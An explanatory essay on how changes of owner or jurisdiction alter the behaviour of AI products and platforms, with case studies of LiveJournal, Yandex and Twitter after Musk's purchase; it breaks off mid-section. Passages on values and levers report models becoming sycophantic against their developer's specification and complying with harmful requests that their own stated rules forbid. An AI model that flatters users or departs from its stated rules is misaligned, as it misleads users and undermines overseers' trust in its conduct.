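# How a change of owner or jurisdiction alters the values of an AI product

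## What a product's values are and how an owner can change them

Investors buy the companies that own chatbots, coding agents and social platforms, and founders merge them or take them public. Governments sometimes force a sale or pass a law that binds whoever runs the company. The product usually keeps its name, but its behaviour may change. A chatbot may start refusing questions it used to answer, or a feed may move posts to the top that it used to place far down. Scholars have studied for decades whether newspapers change when their owners do. The same question about AI products is newer and somewhat harder, because a company can alter such a product's output in at least six places, most of them out of public view.

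### Values as behaviour

A product's values are the stable patterns in what it answers, refuses, favours and ranks higher. This definition doesn't depend on whether the software believes anything or how the company describes the product.

Developers publish only part of their rules, so Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, infers the rest from how AI systems answer political questions and calls the result a "revealed alignment policy". (An LLM, or large language model, is the trained program at the core of a chatbot.) Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT engaged with every kind of user and mirrored each one's views, while Google's Gemma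 refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else.

A single bias score would hide most of that. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should always be legal), a system that refuses every question, a system that gives everyone the same balanced answer, and a system that gives liberals and conservatives opposite answers can all average 5, since scorers typically put a refusal at the midpoint. Timoneda therefore writes the pattern as π(e, s, τ | u, t), where e is whether the system takes a position, s is the position, and τ is whatever it conveys without taking one, for example through the wording of a refusal. All three may depend on the user's apparent identity u and the topic t. A new owner has changed the product's values if π shifts for some users on some topic, even when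 the average stays the same.

A content policy, by contrast, is a set of written rules on what a product may say, show or refuse. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution". Products follow such documents imperfectly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts written for each statement in three developers' published guidelines, and used each developer's own model to judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic's models met their company's rules about 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Some of the failures came from how the rules were drafted. The judges marked down models for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's text called for a disclaimer and generic advice in emergencies. But loose wording doesn't explain every failure. In April 2025, with no change of owner, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o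 more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree, which contradicted the company's own specification.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their own safety rules and then tested whether they followed them. Across 47,496 observations, models frequently complied with harmful requests in categories that their stated rules required them to always refuse. Whether a product's written policy has changed is therefore weak evidence of whether the product itself has.

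### Owner, controller and jurisdiction

The legal owner of a company holds its shares. The controller, who may be somebody else, is the person or body able to decide its policy. The jurisdiction is the state whose law and officials can compel the company to act. Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, traced the owners of thousands of news sites. Where they could, they recorded voting rights rather than rights to the profits, on the premise that votes put an owner in a position to shape editorial decisions. The same premise seems right for AI companies.

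Each of the three can change while the other two stay the same. X, the social platform formerly called Twitter, has had two new legal owners since Elon Musk bought it. His AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acquired X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control", and Musk decided policy before and after them.

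Control of a company can change hands without a sale. *Who Will Own TikTok in the US* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Reddit's majority shareholders keep their shares but give their board votes to the chief executive by proxy.

Jurisdiction can change while a company's owners and managers stay the same, either because the company enters a new country or because its own state writes a new law. In 2023 China issued Interim Measures that require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national unity. Those rules directly affect how a product answers political questions. Timoneda points out that the European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to be transparent and to manage systemic risk.

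A change of control is a transaction or order that gives a different person or body the power to decide policy, so many widely reported mergers do not count as one.

### Who holds the votes, and what that does to the rules

*From Murdoch to Musk* (Leerssen, 2025) makes the fullest argument about how different controllers affect content rules, applying research on press barons to online platforms. That research gives the argument reasonable support. *Does Media Ownership Matter for Journalistic Content?* (2025) reviewed 56 empirical studies, and the vast majority found that ownership affects content, though a few found no systematic influence.

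At Apple and Microsoft ownership is dispersed, and the only holders above 6 percent are asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest on behalf of many clients. Leerssen expects such owners to follow a "market logic", caring about profit and mostly leaving management alone. For content rules that should mean cheap, automated moderation and some care not to put off advertisers. Control then rests with hired executives, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote in 1932 of large companies with scattered shareholders. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian and Sonnenfeld, 2026) argues that a dominant shareholder keeps managers from exploiting a lack of oversight. The argument concerns business performance, but for a product's values the same arrangement is a risk, because one person's opinions face fewer obstacles.

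Listed companies usually create a controlling shareholder by issuing dual-class shares, some with many votes and others with few. *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation*, a later keynote by Leerssen, reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13.5 percent of the shares of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but about 61 percent of the votes. Two founders share control of Alphabet, Google's parent, though they have stepped back from daily management. Concentrated control permits what Leerssen calls a "private logic", in which the owner's personal or political aims can shape the rules even at a financial loss.

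The purest case is a private company with one dominant owner. Leerssen's example is X under Musk, who said he had not bought it to make money. The owner's dominance matters here more than the company's private status. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is also private, but its founders hold only about 20 percent. X is now part of SpaceX, which has sold shares to the public under a structure that was to leave Musk with about 82.4 percent of the votes. The listing brought more disclosure but no change in who controls the company.

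Leerssen treats the 2026 transfer of TikTok's American operations as a case of state direction, in which a government influences who sets the rules by choosing when to approve or block a sale. Leerssen writes, "While the EU writes laws, the US buys shares." The phrase is slightly inaccurate because private investors bought the stakes, but a government with power over a company's permission to operate can influence policy without owning shares.

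Some AI companies fit none of these forms. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its voting structure. A company made up of the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. If fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days, the share and its votes disappear, so control of Anthropic could change without a sale.

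Leerssen cautions that the scheme's private and market logics often predict the same decision, because a rule change that pleases the owner may also please a regulator or cut costs. Departures from ordinary commercial moderation are also hard to spot, because there is little agreement on what it looks like.

### The levers, from training data to screen

A controller can change a product's behaviour by technical or organisational means, the earliest of which is changing the pretraining data. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so adding or removing text changes what the model learns. Outsiders can also influence this data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government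 control of the press already affects models through their training data, and that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The paper's audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, although repeating a phrase is not the same as endorsing it.

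Post-training comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first show the model example questions with good answers; as few as 1,000 pairs can be enough. The model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, human raters rank them, and further training pushes the model towards answers that would rank highly. The raters follow guidelines that contain many judgement calls, such as which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration, and when the model should decline to answer. An owner can rewrite these guidelines. Timoneda notes that each new release can repeat these steps under new rules for much less than the cost of training a model from scratch. AI systems now do some of the ranking, which adds at least one more step between the written rules and the model's behaviour.

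The system prompt is text that the operator gives the model before the user's message. It may include instructions on how to handle politics or a named person. Changing it does not alter the model's weights and takes far less time than retraining.

Many assistants also search for documents before they answer, so whoever picks the sources and their order influences the answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles, partly to examine how retrieving from such sources affects a model's responses. On a social platform, an owner can change the product's values mainly by changing the ranking, which determines which of the existing posts a user sees.

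Filters operate outside the model. Some block a request before it reaches the model, and others change or remove an answer before the user sees it, so a user may see a refusal that the model did not generate.

Last, the company can serve a different model under the same product name. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits showing that providers may already do a milder form of this by serving "quantized" variants, whose weights are rounded off to save computing power, without disclosing it.

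All six can look alike from outside. If a chatbot stops discussing a politician, an observer usually can't tell whether the cause is new guidelines for raters, a new line in its prompt or a new filter.

### From a new controller to a changed answer

A new controller changes a product's values through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The controller appoints managers, who hire and dismiss staff and write new rules. Somebody then applies the rules to the product, and its answers change.

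The controller may not care. Whistleblower accounts suggest that Zuckerberg left most content questions to professional staff for years, though he had enough votes to decide them himself. Staff may also resist. Bernard reports Leerssen's third force, the "professional logic" of trust and safety workers, who write and enforce a platform's rules. They lack the formal protection from owners that newsrooms often have, but the complexity of the systems they run gives them some autonomy, although an owner can still remove them. *Platforms Are People Too* likewise argues for studying these firms as organisations of teams and individuals, which helps explain why one owner's wishes can produce uneven results.

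A company may also fail to enforce its new rules, or its attempts to change a model may not have the intended effect. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter users whatever the guidelines require. A company that builds on somebody else's model may have no say over that model's original training.

A controller with enough authority can also order a change to a prompt or a ranking system before anyone writes a rule. *The Great Sysop* (Magalhães, Iglesias Keller and Gorwa, 2026) compiles more than 1,500 events from Twitter's transformation into X and describes power shifting to Musk while the company put existing governance mechanisms to new uses. An observer who waits for a new written policy would miss this kind of change.

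### Three tests for blaming the owner

Products often change for reasons unrelated to ownership, so different answers after a sale are weak evidence that the sale caused them. Three tests help determine whether it did.

For the timing to fit, the change should have begun only after the new controller could act, allowing for the lag between a decision and its effect on users. Matter and Widmer checked this for news sites. They found that outlets' coverage had not been converging before they came under common ownership; if anything, it had been diverging.

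If a new owner caused a change, a comparison product that kept its owner should not have changed in the same way. In the news study, similarity of coverage averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for outlets with the same immediate owner, and 0.04 for outlets with different ones. But owners may buy outlets that are already alike, so Matter and Widmer compared the same pairs of outlets with and without a shared owner. Similarity was 0.33 higher when they shared one. The link between shared ownership and similar tone was also about twice as strong for political news as for other news, which looks more like owners influencing coverage than sister papers sharing articles. The study was still not an experiment. In an influential 2010 paper, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro attributed the slant of American newspapers mainly to what readers wanted, and users, advertisers and governments can influence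 an AI product in the same way.

Meta does poorly on this test. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced an end to professional fact-checking and looser rules on hateful speech. This looks like one man's decision, but YouTube, which Alphabet owns, and LinkedIn, which belongs to widely held Microsoft, moved in a similar direction that year. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the whole industry was responding to a new president or whether, as Leerssen suggests, Zuckerberg went first and made it easier for the others to follow, which would make them a poor comparison group.

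The last test is to undo the suspected intervention and see whether the old behaviour returns. This can mean removing the new line from the system prompt, switching off the filter, or restoring the previous weights. If the old answers come back and nothing else has changed, coincidence is a poor explanation. The company can run this test easily, but outsiders can run it only if they can obtain the prompt or download the weights. Undoing a change to pretraining data is barely practical for anyone, so researchers have instead trained models on additional material and observed the effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes work in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

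Of the three tests, reversal gives the strongest evidence of what changed the answers but the weakest evidence of who wanted them changed, because an employee can edit a prompt without orders. Tying the edit to the owner requires the other two tests, an internal document, or a public statement by the owner about what the product should answer.

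## LiveJournal and Yandex: new owners and Russian law

The blogging site LiveJournal and the Russian search company Yandex predate today's chatbots, but they help separate the effect of a new owner from that of a new jurisdiction. LiveJournal had a Russian owner for more than nine years before it put its users under Russian law. Yandex's news headlines changed under state pressure years before the company sold its news service.

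### LiveJournal under American and Russian law

Brad Fitzpatrick, an American, started LiveJournal in 1999, and the San Francisco firm Six Apart bought it in January 2005. The site grew so popular in Russia that its name became the Russian word for blogging. In October 2006 Six Apart licensed SUP, a new Moscow media company, to run the Russian part of the site. Six Apart sold the whole site to SUP on 3 December 2007. According to Six Apart's announcement, *LiveJournal & SUP* (2007), Russian LiveJournal then made up 28 percent of the monthly audience.

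SUP promised that little would change. It set up an American company, LiveJournal, Inc., to run the site from San Francisco, and an advisory board to which users would elect two members. Some users still worried about their data because one of SUP's owners, Alexander Mamut, was a businessman friendly to the Kremlin. In The Moscow Times' *Mamut Buys LiveJournal Site*, SUP's strategy director replied that LiveJournal would remain an American company under Californian law.

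It did so on paper for nine years. But Russian officials could put pressure on the site without owning or hosting it, by cutting off its Russian readers. In July 2012 a court in the Yaroslavl region blocked all of LiveJournal over a single page of allegedly "extremist" material. Index on Censorship (2012) reported that even Roskomnadzor, the state telecommunications regulator, opposed the ban.

On 13 March 2014 the Prosecutor General's Office ordered a block on the LiveJournal blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. ProPublica's *U.S. Company Helps Russia Block Prominent Putin Critic* showed that readers in Russia then got an error page with LiveJournal's own logo, while readers in the United States could still open the blog. LiveJournal's chief executive told ProPublica that the Russian parent company had no influence and that staff followed the site's terms and American law. But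 American law did not require this block, and on the error page LiveJournal attributed it to "the decision of authorities in your area". Navalny later wrote that access returned after a year and a half, once his team had removed every post.

In December 2016 LiveJournal moved its servers from California to Russia. Its official news posts didn't mention the move, and MetaFilter's forum discussion *LiveJournal represents social media without borders* (2016) describes how users worked it out from network addresses. According to a Russian blogger quoted there, LiveJournal, Inc. had refused to hand over his personal data in a criminal case against him, saying the request had no legal basis. He expected the security services to get such data directly once the servers were in Russia.

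LiveJournal's new user agreement of 4 April 2017 banned "political solicitation materials" unless the user had a separate agreement with the site. It also banned actions "contradictory to the laws of the Russian Federation", as quoted by Gizmodo. *Livejournal New User Agreement*, a blog post by a long-standing user, quoted more clauses. Anyone who opened a page accepted the agreement as an offer under Russia's Civil Code. The site would store records of users' messages for a year and give them to the authorities on lawful request. Bloggers shared liability for their readers' comments, and a blog with more than 3,000 readers in a day came under special Russian rules.

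These terms applied to users everywhere. Engadget (2017) pointed out that the English version opened with a notice that only the Russian text was binding. Media.am, an Armenian site about the media, still named Mamut as the owner but reported that the operator had changed from LiveJournal, Inc. to SUP Media. The jurisdiction had therefore changed without a change of owner.

The new terms came nine years and four months after the sale but little more than three months after the server move, which suggests that the change of jurisdiction prompted them rather than the change of owner. Russian law had also become much stricter since the sale. In 2012 the state gained the power to block sites without a court order, and in 2016 it required online services to retain users' communications.

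Even so, the law does not explain every clause. Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer quoted in Global Voices' *After Moving Servers to Russia, LiveJournal Bans 'Political Solicitation'* (2017), said that Russian federal law doesn't use the term "political solicitation" and regulates only election campaigning. Samvel Martirosyan, a media researcher, told Media.am that SUP had simply brought its terms into line with Russian rules. That fairly describes the clauses on data and popular blogs, but Gainutdinov's more specific objection seems stronger for the ban on political material. SUP chose the wording of that ban, perhaps as a precaution, and left itself free to decide what counted as political.

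### Fifteen approved outlets

Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine. Until 2022, its home page carried five top headlines from Yandex.News, which originally gathered stories from about 6,000 sources. *Toxic assets* (Reiter, 2022) uses accounts from current and former employees to explain how the state gained influence over those headlines.

Officials from the presidential administration first came to Yandex in 2008, after the war in South Ossetia. They asked it to show only approved sources on the home page and to give them access to the page's controls "in the event of war". Managers talked them out of it. In 2015 the officials returned and demanded a list of three to five approved outlets. Yandex settled on 15 of the 50 most cited. An employee who helped compile the list told Reiter that some were not in the top 20 but the administration liked them.

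Yandex started using the list around the time of a Russian law on news aggregators, which passed in 2016 and took effect in 2017. The law makes an aggregator responsible for the accuracy of the news it shows, except for stories from registered outlets. It also requires the aggregator's owner to be Russian or legally resident in Russia.

This law gave Yandex a reason to drop foreign media and blogs, but not to exclude Novaya Gazeta or the radio station Ekho Moskvy, which were both registered in Russia and often cited. Former employees said neither could reach the top five. When Reiter asked, Yandex did not acknowledge a list and said an algorithm chose the stories by the number of reports, the speed of publication and readers' interest. An algorithm can use those signals and still draw on only 15 outlets, so Yandex's answer doesn't contradict the employees.

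Nobody had bought Yandex at this point, and users saw no new written policy. In 2019, again without a sale, the company agreed to give the state more say in its operational decisions, according to Fortune (2022). The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management* reports that by the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only state-friendly outlets appeared in the top headlines.

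### What the audits measured

Google is a useful comparison because it served the same Russian users but had an American owner. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars, 2022) tested Google and Yandex just after a Moscow court had ordered both to stop showing results for "Smart Voting", Navalny's scheme for uniting opposition votes. From 10 to 20 September 2021, the researchers simulated a person browsing and collected the top ten results for that phrase.

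Neither company obeyed the order literally, which would have been technically difficult. Google kept linking to the Navalny team's sites, including one that the government had blocked. Yandex removed these links, except for one that appeared on 13 September. About half the links on each engine were neutral. Almost all of Google's other links supported Smart Voting, while on Yandex hostile pages consistently outnumbered supportive ones. The two companies clearly responded to the same order differently, though Google's results were not a neutral baseline either.

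*Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) examined searches about the false claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. For the Russian query, Kremlin-sponsored sources made up 89.5 percent of Yandex's results and 42.9 percent of Google's. For the Ukrainian query, the shares were 38.4 and 1.5 percent. The search language made a large difference on both engines, probably in part because so much Russian-language material on the subject came from state media.

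On everyday searches, however, one study found more state media on Google than on Yandex. In *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?*, Erhardt and Khanna (2023) took the queries trending on Google in Russia each day from December 2021 to 1 March 2022, whatever their subject, and ran them on both engines. Six state-controlled outlets supplied 7.74 percent of first-page results on Google and 3.73 percent on Yandex.

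However, Google showed more news of every kind. A comparison group of five other outlets, including the BBC and Novaya Gazeta, appeared 3.45 times as often on Google as on Yandex. State outlets outnumbered this group about four to one on Google and seven to one on Yandex. Google users therefore saw more state media in total, but it made up a larger share of the news on Yandex. The comparison group included Interfax, which Reiter's sources place on the approved list, so the Yandex ratio may be too low.

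The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) provides the most informative test of the effect of jurisdiction. It compares Yandex searches made from Russian and American network addresses. A search for Facebook's web address returned nothing in Russia and 932,000 results in the United States. The owner and the software were the same in both searches, so the user's location probably caused the difference.

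DFRLab also compared Yandex with Google on 16 and 17 March. Only one of Yandex's top ten results for "protests" reported factually on Russia's anti-war demonstrations, whereas every result on Google's first page discussed them. The searcher's location did not fully explain Yandex's results, since even from an American address it returned no pictures of Marina Ovsyannikova, the editor who had interrupted a state news broadcast with an anti-war sign. DFRLab tried only a handful of terms, so its findings are weaker evidence about Yandex as a whole than the larger audits are.

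None of these audits tested Alice, Yandex's assistant, or the company's YandexGPT language models, and findings about search cannot establish which subjects those products refuse to discuss. A Russian assistant that refuses questions about Vladimir Putin isn't necessarily following Russian law, since Google's chatbot has also refused such questions.

### The sale to VK and the split

After the invasion, Yandex employees asked their managers to take the news off the home page. According to five people at the meeting who spoke to Reiter, the chief executive, Yelena Bunina, answered that removing it would bring ten minutes of glory, and then everything would go back to normal except that Yandex would be gone. Managers feared that the state would nationalise the company and decided to sell.

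The buyer was VK, which owns Russia's VKontakte social network. The companies announced the deal on 28 April 2022, and Yandex (2022) confirmed a binding agreement on 23 August. The deal covered Yandex.News, the recommendation service Zen and the Yandex home page, which was to become dzen.ru, with VK controlling its content. In exchange, Yandex received a food delivery business. The sale closed on 12 September, according to VK (2022).

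Companies affiliated with the state gas producer Gazprom control VK (Bloomberg, 2022). VK's head, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior official in the presidential administration who, according to Reiter's sources, already oversaw the news on Yandex. Control of the headlines therefore passed from a company under Kremlin pressure to one with family ties to the Kremlin.

The state also had to approve what happened to the rest of Yandex, whose parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch. The Moscow Times (2023), citing other outlets' anonymous sources, reported that a government commission first agreed to let the parent take $250 million out of the Russian business, then cut the sum to about $70–80 million after co-founder Arkady Volozh condemned the invasion. On 5 February 2024 the parent announced it would sell the Russian operations to a group of Russian investors. The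 Naked Pravda podcast discussed the deal that month in *Yandex's restructuring and the future of Kremlin tech control*. The sale closed in July 2024. The audits of 2021 and early 2022 predate it, so they cannot show whether the new owners changed search results.

### Would the rules have changed without a sale?

Yandex began using the approved list about six years before VK bought the news service, so the sale cannot have caused it. Instead, state control of the headlines seems to have damaged Yandex's reputation and led the company to sell. The sale may still have made the change harder to reverse, because Yandex staff who had argued for removing the headlines no longer had any authority over them.

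Russian law bound these services whoever owned them, and for blocked websites the evidence supports attributing the changes to the law rather than the owners. In April 2022 Yandex and VK, which then had different owners, both removed Meduza, Deutsche Welle and other independent outlets from search results and cited Russian law (The Moscow Times, 2022). The following month Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) found its own links missing from both companies' search engines.

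But a company could refuse if it could survive without its Russian business. According to Freedom House, the authorities blocked LinkedIn, which had an American owner, after it declined to store Russian users' data in the country. Yandex earned most of its money in Russia and had thousands of employees there, so refusal could have ended the company. Ownership matters here because it affects how much a company could lose if it refuses the state's demands.

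An American owner of LiveJournal would probably have faced the same choice as LinkedIn. It could have complied only for Russian readers, as LiveJournal did with Navalny's blog in 2014. Russian law explains why users in Russia got new rules in 2017, but the owner seems to have chosen to apply them to Americans too.

LiveJournal's agreement is still an offer under the Russian Civil Code. *Political discussions which are against the government-advocated value are prohibited* (ThePainofTOS, 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of terms of service, quotes a clause against indecent material that shows "explicit disrespect" for the state or its authorities. That clause repeats a Russian law of March 2019 almost word for word, so the legislature wrote the rule. Archive Team's *LiveJournal* reports that since 29 December 2025 only verified accounts, registered bloggers and users with a high score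 on the site have been able to post.

The state now also depends less on companies' cooperation. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes a system that combines mass shutdowns of mobile internet with deep packet inspection, which identifies and blocks traffic as it crosses the network. These controls can block Russian users' access to a service even if its owner refuses every request.

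## Twitter after its sale to Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. The company stayed under American law, unlike LiveJournal, which changed jurisdiction in 2017 under the same owner. Musk took Twitter private and could set its policy alone, which allowed for what Leerssen calls a "private logic". Between his offer in April 2022 and the purchase, Musk criticised Twitter's moderation and promised to lift its permanent ban on Donald Trump.

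### What changed, and how quickly

In the first month the company cut its staff, restored banned accounts and stopped enforcing a major rule. By the next spring it had also changed its ranking of posts and its rules on hateful conduct.

| Date | Change | Lever | Time since the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Musk starts dismissing the top executives | Staff | Same day |
| Early November 2022 | Twitter lays off about half its workforce | Staff | About a week |
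| 9 November 2022 | Twitter starts selling its blue tick | Paid verification | 13 days |
| 19 November 2022 | Twitter restores Trump's account | Account bans | 23 days |
| 23 November 2022 | Twitter stops enforcing its rule on COVID-19 misinformation | Content policy | 27 days |
| 25 November 2022 | Twitter announces an amnesty for banned accounts | Account bans | 29 days |
| December 2022 | Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers | Advisers | Under 7 weeks |
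| By early April 2023 | Feeds show more posts from strangers and from Musk | Ranking | 5 months or less |
| 8 April 2023 | Twitter drops its ban on misgendering | Content policy | 163 days |
| 17 April 2023 | Twitter says it will label some hateful posts that it used to remove | Enforcement | 172 days |

These intervals start at the sale because Musk couldn't act before it. Most are longer than the true lag because they include the time he took to decide.

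Outsiders can't date the ranking change precisely. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) reports only that it happened in 2023 and cites press coverage from early April. Paid verification also affected what users saw, because paying accounts gained prominence, according to King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026). The blue tick used to show that Twitter had checked who ran an account. From November 2022 users could buy one for $8 a month, though the company soon paused sales for about a month because some buyers were impersonating well-known companies.

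Twitter even stopped enforcing one of its written rules, the policy on COVID-19 misinformation, at least three days before it told anyone. It had labelled misleading posts about the disease since May 2020. A one-sentence notice gave 23 November 2022 as the day enforcement ended, but the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that a copy of the page archived on 26 November had no such notice. Users spotted the notice on the evening of 28 November, according to CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy*.

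In 2018, Twitter banned misgendering, which it defined as deliberately using the wrong gender or a former name for a transgender person. It announced an update to its abuse policy on 7 April 2023, and NBC Washington used archived pages to show that the ban disappeared a day later. On 17 April, Twitter announced a switch from removal to warning labels (Fortune, 2023).

### Staff cuts as a lever

An owner can change a product by cutting staff, even if its policy stays the same. The rules still ban the same posts, but fewer people find and remove them. Outsiders can't easily see this happen, and the best figures on Twitter's cuts exist only because Australia's online safety regulator used its legal powers to demand them.

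According to Twitter's answers, published in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the company cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent after the sale, the moderators it employed directly by 52 percent, and the engineers who worked on safety by 80 percent. Nobody worked full time on hateful conduct alone, although broader teams covered the subject. The median time to respond to users' reports rose by 20 percent for posts and 75 percent for direct messages. The delay mattered more for direct messages because Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful conduct in them.

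The cuts coincided with the return of banned users. By the end of May 2023, Twitter had restored 6,103 accounts, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct. eSafety understands that these figures cover only Australia, and media reports put the worldwide total above 62,000. The company said it gave none of the returning accounts extra scrutiny. Any measure of the smaller staff's effect therefore also includes the effect of a larger workload.

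Some of these changes might have happened under the old owners. Meta laid off about 13 percent of its employees in November 2022, and both Facebook and YouTube restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. But neither company cut half its workforce or offered a general amnesty, and Musk dismissed Twitter's managers himself. It seems safe to attribute the scale and speed of the changes to him, but their effects on what people posted and read are harder to establish.

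### Hate speech

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) counted hateful posts in English from January 2022 to early June 2023. They randomly chose five-minute periods, collected posts from those periods containing slurs on a fixed list, and used an automated rating tool to discard posts that were not toxic or were mainly sexual. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found that 91 used a slur in a clearly derogatory way.

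Hateful posts rose by about 50 percent after the sale, from an estimated average of 2,179 a week to 3,246, while ordinary posts rose by 8 percent. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, by 260 percent, compared with 42 percent for racist slurs and about 30 percent for homophobic ones.

In December 2022 Musk said that hate speech was getting fewer views. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes as a substitute. Total likes on hateful posts rose 70 percent. The paper gives two figures for the rise in likes on ordinary posts, 4 and 24 percent, both far smaller. The rise in likes on hateful posts makes Musk's statement hard to believe, though it doesn't directly disprove it.

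The rise began shortly before the sale, when Musk could not yet change anything, which counts against blaming him if the timing test is read strictly. However, he had been promising looser moderation for months, and Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have acted on the promise early. If so, an owner can affect what a platform contains before he controls it. They also mention the American midterm elections of November 2022 and make no claim about the cause.

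### Less reliable links

The decline in the quality of shared news fits the date of the sale better. *Declining information quality under new platform governance* (Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of posts from January 2022 to April 2023. One came from a fixed panel of 1.6 million American users matched to voter records, and the other was a random 10 percent of all posts worldwide. The study scored each link to a news site with ratings from the company NewsGuard, which run from 0 to 100. The Wall Street Journal gets 100, the New York Post 69.5 and Infowars 7.5.

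They then fitted a line to the monthly average score that could both jump and change slope at the sale:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Sₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the average score in month t, β₁ is the trend before the sale, and Dₜ is 0 before the sale and 1 after it, so β₂ is the immediate change. Sₜ counts the months since the sale, so β₃ is the change in the trend, and εₜ is the error term. In the voter panel, the average rose by 0.34 points a month before the sale, dropped 1.45 points at the sale, and then fell by 0.37 points a month. In the 10 percent sample, it dropped 1.39 points at the sale and then fell by 0.27 points a month. When Özturan and colleagues moved the sale date one, two or three months earlier in the analysis, they found no significant drop.

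These are small changes to an average of about 84, and around 90 percent of the links still went to sources above NewsGuard's threshold for credibility. The decline came mostly from a drop in links to reliable sources, which fell by about 17 percent in the 10 percent sample, while links to unreliable sources barely changed.

The average score of shared links can also fall because users leave. Suppose five people share links that score 95 and five others share links that score 75, for an average of 85. If two of the first group leave, the average falls to 82.5, even though nobody who remains has changed what they share. This hypothetical drop is larger than the one Özturan and colleagues measured at the sale. Their fixed panel keeps newcomers from affecting the result, but a panel member who stops posting still drops out of the average. They could not determine how much of the decline came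 from departures and how much from ranking, looser moderation or restored accounts. They also measured what people shared, which may differ from what people saw.

### Opinions before and after

*Buying Followers* handles departures better because it follows people whether or not they stayed. Serlin and Yorgason used a panel of Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly, with data from January 2020 to September 2024. They compared people who had used Twitter daily in May 2021, well before the sale, with people who had used it less often or not at all. Opinions drift for many reasons, so they subtracted the change among the other respondents from the change among daily users:

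effect = (daily users after − daily users before) − (others after − others before)

If daily users moved 5 points to the right while everybody else moved 4, the estimated effect would be 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that the two groups would have moved by the same amount without the sale.

Nobody can observe that directly, but Serlin and Yorgason tested it in several ways. Before the sale, daily users had not been moving to the right. The estimate hardly changed when they allowed for separate trends by age group, gender, race, education level and party. People who resembled daily Twitter users but did not use Twitter daily showed no shift. Heavy users of other social networks showed little or none.

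Across 8,362 respondents and 145 questions, daily Twitter users became 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations more conservative relative to other respondents. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) The most cautious estimate equals 15 percent of the gap between Black and white respondents. Daily users moved most on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, and did not move on climate change, abortion or immigration. Serlin and Yorgason point out that this roughly matches Musk's views, since he runs an electric car company and has opposed limits on abortion. The match is suggestive, but it would be easy to find some resemblance to his views in many other patterns.

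Despite this shift, the Republican Party did not become more popular overall. Republicans who used Twitter daily came to like their party more, but strong Democrats came to like the Republican Party less. Democrats who stopped using the site daily also turned against the Republican Party, while the views of those who kept using it daily did not change significantly.

Liberals were also much more likely to leave, so a survey of X's 2024 users would have shown a more conservative group even if nobody had changed their mind. Serlin and Yorgason avoided this error by grouping people by their use in 2021 and continuing to count those who quit. But their result therefore averages people who saw the new X with people who had left it. When they separated the two groups, those who had given up daily use by 2024 showed no shift, and those who had stayed showed a larger one. This comparison can't show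 X's own effect, because people chose whether to stay, and those open to the new content may have been more inclined to do so.

### An experiment on the feed

Random assignment largely removes that difficulty. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds. One was X's ranked feed, and the other was its chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

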